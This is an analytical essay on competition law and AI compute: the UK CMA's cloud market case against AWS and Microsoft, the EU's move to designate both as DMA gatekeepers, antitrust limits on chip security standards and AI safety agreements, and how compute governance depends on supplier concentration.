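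The CMA's most specific finding was that Microsoft's software licensing weakened its two main competitors, AWS and Google. Many businesses depend on Windows Server, SQL Server and other Microsoft programs and want to run them in the cloud. AWS and Google have to buy these programs from Microsoft, and can pay more for some of them than some Azure customers do. Customers also mostly cannot transfer their existing licences to AWS or Google. This is close to the self-preferencing and tying that Belfield and Hua had in mind, but by Microsoft rather than AWS.

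The CMA was less concerned about discounts for committed spending, which most resemble an exclusivity incentive. They are widespread, but the CMA decided that rivals could compete against them profitably. It reached a similar view of cloud credits, the free computing that providers give to attract customers, but warned that larger credits could become harmful.

Microsoft and AWS both criticised the decision, in a story that IT Pro ran under the headline *‘Misses the mark’*.

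### Promises in place of designation

The CMA could have imposed remedies at the end of the investigation. Its inquiry group, the independent panel that ran the case, instead recommended that the CMA's board consider both companies for strategic market status. This designation lets the CMA write tailored rules for a large digital company, then monitor and adjust them. The group believed only this could address all the problems it had found.

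On 25 March 2026 the board decided not to open those cases for the time being, and the CMA announced this six days later. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) lists what AWS and Microsoft had done or promised since the previous summer. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*, reports on the CMA's first check of their progress, in October.

| Problem found in 2025 | Promise by March 2026 | Position in October 2026 |
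|---|---|---|
| Egress fees | No fee for at least 180 days when a customer moves even one service; transfers at cost for customers using several clouds | Both companies had dropped the fees for switching |
| Clouds that work poorly together | Direct links between data centres; a way for customers and rivals to request technical changes | Links had begun with Google; the CMA wanted easier control of logins and access across clouds |
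| Microsoft's licence terms | No material change | The CMA proposed strategic market status for Microsoft's business software |

Some of these promises covered steps the companies had already taken under the EU's Data Act. Microsoft had capped its standard charges for using several clouds at cost in September 2025, and AWS had published information on moving data. But the promises did extend the period for free switching, which had been 60 days at Microsoft and 90 at AWS. Both companies also agreed to write the new terms into their British contracts, so a customer charged the old fee can rely on its contract.

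The CMA has less to rely on. The law firm Macfarlanes explains in *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* (2026) that without a designation, there is no statutory system for monitoring or enforcing the promises, and competitors have no formal right to take part. If the promises fail, the CMA must complete a designation case before it can impose rules. Kirkwood also stresses in *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules* (2026) that the board passed over the binding route its own investigators had recommended.

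Kip Meek, who had chaired the inquiry group, nevertheless told The Stack that the decision was "perfectly sensible and pragmatic". In the same article, Simon Hansford of Civo, a smaller cloud provider, warned that voluntary commitments are hard to enforce. Voluntary changes reached customers within months, and technically detailed remedies are easy to get wrong, but the arrangement depends on the companies believing that the CMA would otherwise act.

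The CMA chose the behavioural remedies that Belfield and Hua expected authorities to avoid, even though formal powers would have made monitoring easier, and did not propose splitting up either cloud business. The British case is some evidence against Belfield and Hua's hope that structural remedies would suit compute. Dividing a data-centre business may be feasible, but the CMA was trying to make it cheaper for customers to leave.

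Licensing was the one area where the CMA saw no material progress, and on 14 May 2026 it opened a separate investigation into Microsoft's business software, including Windows and Office. It has proposed a designation and must make its final decision by 13 February 2027, according to its *Proposed decision* (2026). Microsoft disagrees, and says its products, including its AI assistant Copilot, are open and work with others. Authorities in Brazil and Japan are also examining Microsoft's conduct in cloud computing.

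Microsoft welcomed what it described as a finding that its cloud position did not justify designation. Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026) reports that the CMA is still keeping a full cloud investigation under review. In November the CMA began collecting evidence on how developers manage logins and on Kubernetes, software for running applications across many machines, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026). The next progress report is due in spring 2027.

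### Are AWS and Azure gatekeepers?

The EU has moved towards binding rules under its Digital Markets Act (DMA), which places special duties on "gatekeepers", large companies whose platforms connect businesses with their customers. Amazon and Microsoft are already gatekeepers for other services. A company normally qualifies if it is large enough and its platform has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. AWS and Azure do not meet the numerical thresholds, but the European Commission can also designate a service after a market investigation. It opened one into each on 18 November 2025.

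On 25 June 2026 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that both AWS and Azure should be designated as gatekeepers. Its *Commission reaches preliminary position* (2026) cites their turnover, their investment, their long-standing lead and the cost of leaving them. The Commission also thinks that AI tools and partnerships have become a "decisive factor" when customers choose a cloud provider, and that AWS and Azure keep much of the extra demand that AI creates.

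The CMA had taken almost the opposite view eleven months earlier, finding that AI played only a limited part in customers' choice of cloud provider, although it expected this to change. The market may have changed quickly in between, but the two authorities also asked different questions. The CMA asked whether AI had already altered competition between cloud providers, while the Commission asked whether AWS and Azure were likely to stay important.

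ICLE's *Clouded Judgment* argues that the Commission has confused gatekeeping with size. These would be the first designations to rest entirely on qualitative criteria, so the Commission must prove that each service is an important gateway and that its position is entrenched and durable. The objection to "gateway" has some merit. An app developer can reach many phone owners only through an app store, whereas a shopper usually doesn't know or care which cloud an online store runs on, and the store could reach the same shopper from another cloud. The Commission is most convincing when it describes businesses that would find it expensive to move, which is a problem for competition whether or not "gateway" is the best word for it.

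*EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission had drafted its decision. November passed without a designation. On 6 December 2026, *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* (Pritchard, 2026), citing Reuters, still described the designation as forthcoming. Once designated, the companies would have six months to comply.

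It is not yet clear what they would have to change. The DMA's duties mostly suit services such as app stores and search engines, and the Commission has a third investigation open into whether those duties work for cloud computing. Regardless of the outcome, a separate EU law, the Data Act, bans cloud providers from charging customers anything for switching from 12 January 2027.

### Thirty months is five doublings

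Almost 30 months passed between Ofcom's referral and the CMA's acceptance of the commitments. If the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every six months, the rate given in the essay, it would have grown about 32-fold in that time. Over the three and a half years from the start of Ofcom's own study to the acceptance, it would have grown 128-fold.

The European route is faster but still slow. If the Commission designates AWS and Azure in December 2026 and they take the full six months to comply, about 19 months will have passed since it opened its investigations. That is enough time for a little over three doublings, or about ninefold growth.

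This calculation illustrates the worry about speed in Hua and Belfield's companion essay, but it does not show that the British case came too late, because more compute does not by itself change who controls it. AWS and Microsoft led the market throughout, and the CMA had good reason to think they would continue to, so its findings on egress fees and licences were still useful in 2026. Its findings on AI aged much faster. The CMA found that few customers chose a cloud for its AI, but within a year another authority considered AI decisive.

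### Do the remedies reach the compute used for frontier training?

The cloud investigations were mainly about ordinary business customers, such as a bank that keeps its records on AWS and would like to try Google. Companies that train large AI models instead rent AI chips, which the CMA called "accelerated compute". The CMA treated this as a service that other cloud infrastructure cannot replace, with a small number of customers who are mostly model developers. It concluded that this business was not yet having much effect on competition in the wider market. It largely left aside whether developers could get enough chips on fair terms.

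Egress fees hardly matter for training and would not stop a developer from moving to a cloud with a better offer. At nine cents a gigabyte, moving 100 terabytes of text to another cloud costs $9,000. Moving a collection a hundred times larger, perhaps with a lot of video, would cost $900,000, while the compute to train GPT-4 may have cost $100 million.

Hogg and Bulla (2026), of the Foundation for American Innovation, doubt that the fees matter much for ordinary customers either. Their paper, *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive*, calls removing them "benignly unproductive" and urges lawmakers to target the bundles in which large providers sell their services. Unbundling would help a bank more than a model developer, since training clusters generally run on Linux and do not need Windows Server. Direct links between data centres help spread applications over two clouds, but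 they do not turn two sets of chips into one large cluster, because chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly and very fast.

A developer's main difficulty is finding enough chips in one place, so who owns the chips matters more than how easily customers can switch cloud providers. Five companies own most of the world's AI compute, but the British and European cases target only Amazon and Microsoft. They do not cover Google, Meta or Oracle, although Google rents out its own AI chips and competes directly with the developers who use them.

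Newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips add some competition. CoreWeave's revenue rose from $229 million in 2023 to $1.9 billion in 2024, according to its share prospectus, so a newcomer can grow quickly in this part of the market despite the barriers the CMA described. But 62 percent of the 2024 revenue came from Microsoft, and a new supplier adds less competition than its size suggests if a hyperscaler rents most of its capacity.

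The British case against Microsoft's software could help developers indirectly. The CMA wants to check whether businesses can freely choose AI tools other than Copilot, which would make it easier for independent developers to earn the money to pay for compute. A remedy aimed at the supply of compute itself would have to go further, for example by limiting exclusive contracts for chips or by requiring a provider to rent capacity to developers on the same terms as its own AI teams. The Commission's third investigation, into whether the DMA's duties suit the cloud, is the most likely source of such a rule, though its announced subject is unfair practices in cloud computing generally.

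## Hardware security agreements, and whether AI governance needs concentrated compute

The rules on cartels and other agreements, the last of the four branches of competition law, apply to companies that act together, even if none of them is dominant. Belfield and Hua's example in their Verfassungsblog essay is an agreement on security features for AI chips, such as secure enclaves. A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer where a program runs isolated from the rest of the machine. They thought that companies could structure such an agreement lawfully, but that a poorly structured one might shut out new entrants. They did not develop the example further, but *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield 2021), an earlier article on how AI companies can cooperate on safety without breaking competition law, had already set out most of the law it depends on.

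### The European and American tests

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements between companies that restrict competition and may affect trade between member states. Even an informal understanding can count as an agreement, and it can break the law even if nobody carries it out. The fine can reach 10 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, and victims can also sue for damages.

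Some agreements restrict competition "by object", which means that they are so likely to do harm that an authority need not prove their effects. Examples are price fixing, limits on output and payments to a competitor to delay a product. For other agreements, the authority has to show a likely and appreciable effect on competition. Companies can still save a restrictive agreement if they prove that it meets four conditions:

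1. It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
3. Every restriction in it is indispensable to the benefit.
4. It does not let the companies eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

Safety can count as progress. Hua and Belfield cite a 1994 decision in which the European Commission accepted a joint venture between the glassmakers Asahi and Saint-Gobain, partly because their new car glass would make driving safer. But companies rarely win an exemption for an agreement that restricts competition by object.

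The EU is more lenient towards industry standards, which often help products work together. Under the guidelines that Hua and Belfield used, which the Commission revised in 2023, a standard generally falls outside Article 101 if it is unlikely to create market power. A standard that most of the industry will adopt can also fall outside it if companies remain free to develop alternatives, all affected competitors can take part in an open and transparent procedure, and anyone can use the standard on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

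Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that American courts apply one of two tests to agreements between competitors. They usually condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output "per se", without considering any benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Safety is harder to take into account under this test than under the European one. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that price competition between engineers would endanger the public, because the rule of reason does not allow the claim that competition itself is harmful.

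### An open standard or a closed club

Suppose three chip designers, which together sell nearly all the AI chips on the open market, develop a common security module. It reports where a chip is and whether anyone has tampered with it.

In the open version, the designers publish the specification, invite other chip designers and cloud providers to join the work, and license their patents to anyone on fair terms. Nobody has to adopt the module. The designers' market share means the standard will probably create market power, but the agreement meets the conditions for falling outside Article 101. An American court would probably apply the rule of reason and find little harm. The main danger is that the engineers might discuss prices, production plans or launch dates when they meet.

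In the closed version, the designers license the patents only to one another, and the large cloud providers agree with the designers and each other to refuse all other chips. Hua and Belfield regard a standard that forms part of a wider plan to exclude competitors as a restriction by object. The companies could argue that better security is progress, but they would struggle to meet the other three conditions. Less competition could raise prices for customers. The boycott is not indispensable, because the cloud providers could test any chip against published requirements. The boycott could also eliminate most of the remaining competition.

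A start-up might design a chip with its own security module that passes all the same tests. Under the open version of the agreement, it could sell that chip or adopt the common standard. Under the closed version, the cloud providers would refuse to buy the chip, however secure it was. If the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute all joined the boycott, the start-up would lose its largest potential customers. American courts have condemned some group boycotts per se and judged others under the rule of reason, but this one would be hard to defend under either approach.

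It is harder to judge a mixed version, in which the standard is open to everyone but the cloud providers jointly refuse chips that do not meet it. The refusal has a good security reason, since a smuggler could otherwise buy chips without the module. But designers would no longer be free to develop alternatives, so the companies would probably have to satisfy the exemption conditions. Their case would be strongest if they accepted any chip that passed an independent security test, whatever technology it used. A cloud provider could also decide by itself to buy only secure chips, which would involve no agreement with competitors.

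### When a law requires the feature

Felstead notes that AI developers who pause their work because a law requires it do not violate antitrust law. The same reasoning should protect chip designers who install a security module because the law requires it. It would also resolve much of the difficulty with the mixed version, because the legislature would be excluding the insecure chips. But the protection would cover only what the law requires, so a duty to secure chips would not entitle the designers to withhold patents from a competitor or organise a boycott.

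The US Congress has been considering such a law, the Chip Security Act, since May 2025. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it to stop the smuggling of advanced chips to China. A July 2025 draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have required the Commerce Department to issue standards for chip security. A later version, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, would give the department up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism on exported chips that can show whether someone has diverted them.

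According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the committee's text allows several mechanisms, including signals that reveal a chip's location and periodic inspections of data centres. Rehman, a blogger who quotes the bill but has no legal background, argues that inspections should be random, because a company that knows when the auditors are coming can move smuggled chips elsewhere.

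In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that senators planned to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) describes versions of the bill that the full House and a Senate committee had passed by mid-October. In mid-November, American law did not yet require the feature. Congress was still negotiating over the act, and Rehman expected a final text in December.

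Requiring a particular mechanism can also harm competition. Hua and Belfield give the example of a standard that accepts only one company's auditing software, although other programs perform equally well. Companies that had invested in those programs would needlessly face high switching costs. The Commerce Department could cause the same problem if it required a tracking method that only one chip designer could supply. It would do better to specify how reliably a chip must report its location and let designers choose the method.

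People also disagree about whether location tracking would make chips more secure. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* calls it a key proposal for enforcing export controls and examines whether it would be practical and worth the cost. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that tracking could give attackers a new way into systems that run on these chips. If so, companies that adopted tracking by agreement would struggle to prove the benefit that the first exemption condition requires.

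### Safety agreements between AI developers

Some agreements that might make AI safer would have developers do less, and these are much harder to defend under competition law than a chip security standard, which adds something to a product. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed one such agreement, in which developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities and all pause related work when one model fails. Felstead considers four versions of this plan under American law.

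| Version | How it would work | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each developer decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Contract | Developers promise one another to pause when a model fails | High, because this resembles an agreement to restrict output |
| Shared auditor | Each developer signs separately with the same auditor and pauses when any developer's model fails | Substantial, but independent and objective tests could help to bring it under the rule of reason |
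| Legal requirement | A law or regulation orders the pause | None |

A contract limiting the compute each developer uses for training would probably carry the same risk as a contract to pause, since it would also limit what competitors produce. Hua and Belfield reach a similar conclusion about agreements to withhold dangerous research, which an EU authority could treat as restrictions by object. The benefits of withholding research would also be difficult to prove, because the harm avoided by keeping a paper from criminals is harder to measure than a product improvement such as longer battery life in a fire alarm.

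Sharing information is less risky than a joint pause, but the risk depends on what is shared and how. Hua and Belfield are particularly cautious about compute accounting, in which developers report how much compute they use, because it reveals a large part of their costs. They recommend reporting to an independent third party that serves all developers on equal terms and publishes only aggregated or anonymous results. The third party must not pass one developer's information to another. AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, broke competition law by helping to run a chemicals cartel, although it did not sell the chemicals.

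Felstead thinks most safety research would survive a legal challenge but that uncertainty may discourage it. Lawfare also describes fear of antitrust scrutiny as an obstacle, and Anthropic has asked regulators for guidance. OpenAI and Anthropic still tested each other's models in 2025, but only models that were already public. Testing unreleased models would be more useful for safety but would also reveal more about a competitor's plans.

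American guidance has become less clear. In December 2024 the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. These included a "safety zone" for groups with no more than 20 percent of a market, and another for joint research that faced at least three comparable independent efforts. Felstead doubts that the leading AI developers would have qualified for either.

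Hua and Belfield mainly advise companies on how to cooperate under existing law, whereas Felstead proposes changing or clarifying the law. He suggests new guidelines with a safe harbour for safety research. He would also extend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act to cover short, reviewable pauses in response to specific dangers. The Act already guarantees the rule of reason for certain joint research and for standards organisations.

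He also favours an exemption for sharing information about the risks of frontier models, similar to an existing one for cybersecurity threats. A draft from the Law Reform Institute would cover any information "relating to a frontier model risk" that is shared to prevent, investigate or reduce the risk. This is broad enough that a developer could tell its competitors how much compute it had reserved for its next model and call it a warning. The draft lets the authorities ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct, but they would first have to find out about it. A useful condition for such an exemption would be that developers share the information through Hua and Belfield's independent third party, since a safety body can learn about a dangerous model without telling competitors when it will launch.

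### How compute governance uses concentration

CSER's *Competition Law Levers*, a summary of Belfield's 2022 talk, describes competition law as both complementing AI governance and being in tension with it. The tension is clearest in compute governance, which means steering AI development by monitoring, allocating or restricting access to compute. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give four reasons why governments can do this: large data centres are easy to detect, suppliers can deny someone chips, computing power is measurable, and only a few companies control several steps in the supply chain. Belfield, a lead author, had earlier called this concentration of suppliers a reason for competition authorities to pay attention.

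Some of the mechanisms that Sastry and colleagues discuss depend heavily on concentration. For example, a chip could carry a digital licence that a regulator renews periodically, and slow down or stop when the licence expires. One dominant chip designer could build this into most new AI chips, but if there were several smaller designers, a regulator would have to persuade or compel each of them. Sastry and colleagues warn that attackers or governments could abuse this mechanism, and they consider it only for very serious risks.

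*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes a role for cloud providers like that of banks in the fight against money laundering. Providers would secure the models in their data centres, keep records, check who their customers are and what they are doing, and cut off those who break the rules. They could probably use billing records and basic technical data to recognise a large training run and estimate its compute without reading the customer's code. The paper's case study is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

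In a footnote, Heim and colleagues acknowledge the antitrust inquiries into cloud partnerships but expect their proposal to have a limited effect on competition, because it covers only very large providers and customers. This is reasonable for compliance costs, but Google and Amazon supply compute to Anthropic and also compete with it. A provider that checks a competitor's training run learns when it starts and roughly how large it is, and a provider that can cut off customers has power over the competitors it supplies. Sastry and colleagues want regulators to set the conditions for access because providers might be too lenient with paying customers, but providers might also be too strict with competitors.

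### Would more suppliers make AI harder to supervise?

Splitting up cloud companies would create more work for a regulator, but probably a manageable amount. If an authority divided each of the five largest owners of AI compute in two, the regulator would oversee ten companies instead of five. Financial regulators supervise far more banks than that. Most of the chips would still come from the same few designers and factories, so the regulator could use a chip registry, another idea that Sastry and colleagues discuss, to track them from the factory to their buyers.

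A new supplier at an earlier stage could matter more, depending on where it was. American export controls on chipmaking equipment are effective partly because so few companies make it. A second company making machines as advanced as ASML's could undermine the controls if it were in a country that rejected them, but if it were in the Netherlands, the Dutch government could control both companies. Writing about cloud computing, Heim and colleagues similarly warn that AI work could move to countries with weaker oversight. Supervision may therefore depend more on how many governments have to cooperate than on how many companies there are.

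The argument about racing is harder to answer. If more suppliers made compute cheaper, more developers could afford to train frontier models, and each might neglect safety to keep up with the rest. Felstead cites a 2013 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which extra teams and greater hostility between them can both increase the danger. In the model, the danger also increases when teams know more about one another's progress, which complicates Felstead's case for sharing information.

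Concentrated compute has not prevented a race, however. The five largest owners increased their share in 2024 and 2025, yet Lawfare describes the leading developers as working in a "hypercompetitive" environment. Several of the owners compete in this race themselves and finance other competitors. Leaving these companies intact is not enough to slow the race, though breaking them up might make it worse.

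The case against leaving compute concentrated is that its owners could use it to gain influence over customers and governments. Sastry and colleagues name regulatory capture among the dangers of compute governance, and warn that centralised power can suppress dissent and entrench inequality. They note that compute providers do not seem to have used their power for political ends, but might in future. According to the companion essay on Verfassungsblog, a developer that grew rich without attracting public attention could also make regulators unwilling to bring a case. Compute governance could add to this reluctance, because a regulator that relies on a cloud provider for records and enforcement may hesitate to sue it.

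The dispute over the Chip Security Act is a small example. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster later said that Nvidia's staff had told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. If Nvidia had stronger rivals, one of them might have built a working system and shown it to Congress. But if Nvidia agreed to track its chips, most of the world's new AI chips would soon have the feature.

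### Remedies that leave the number of suppliers alone

A competition authority doesn't have to break up a company to reduce its power, and the alternatives would affect AI governance differently.

| Remedy | Number of suppliers to supervise | Possible effect on racing | Effect on private power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split a cloud provider | Rises | Cheaper compute may bring in more developers | Each new company has less |
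| Require access to compute on equal terms | Stays the same | More developers may get enough chips | The provider keeps its chips but loses some discretion |
| Make clouds work together | Stays the same | Probably small for now | Customers can leave more easily |
| Bar cloud providers from investing in developers | Stays the same | Unclear, since developers also lose a source of money | Providers have less reason to favour one developer |

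Interoperability seems the easiest to combine with supervision, and British and European authorities are already pursuing it for ordinary cloud customers. But it could help a developer hide a large project by splitting it among several providers, each of which would see only a small part. Training a frontier model this way is still difficult, though Sastry and colleagues expect better methods to make it easier. Providers would then have to report to a common regulator that could add up a customer's total use.

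Access duties would help smaller developers more, but they conflict with compute governance, which depends on being able to refuse someone chips. A cloud provider obliged to serve every developer could not cut off those who ignore safety rules unless the duty contained an exception. The regulator would have to decide when the exception applied, because a provider that decided for itself could turn away a competitor and call it a safety measure.
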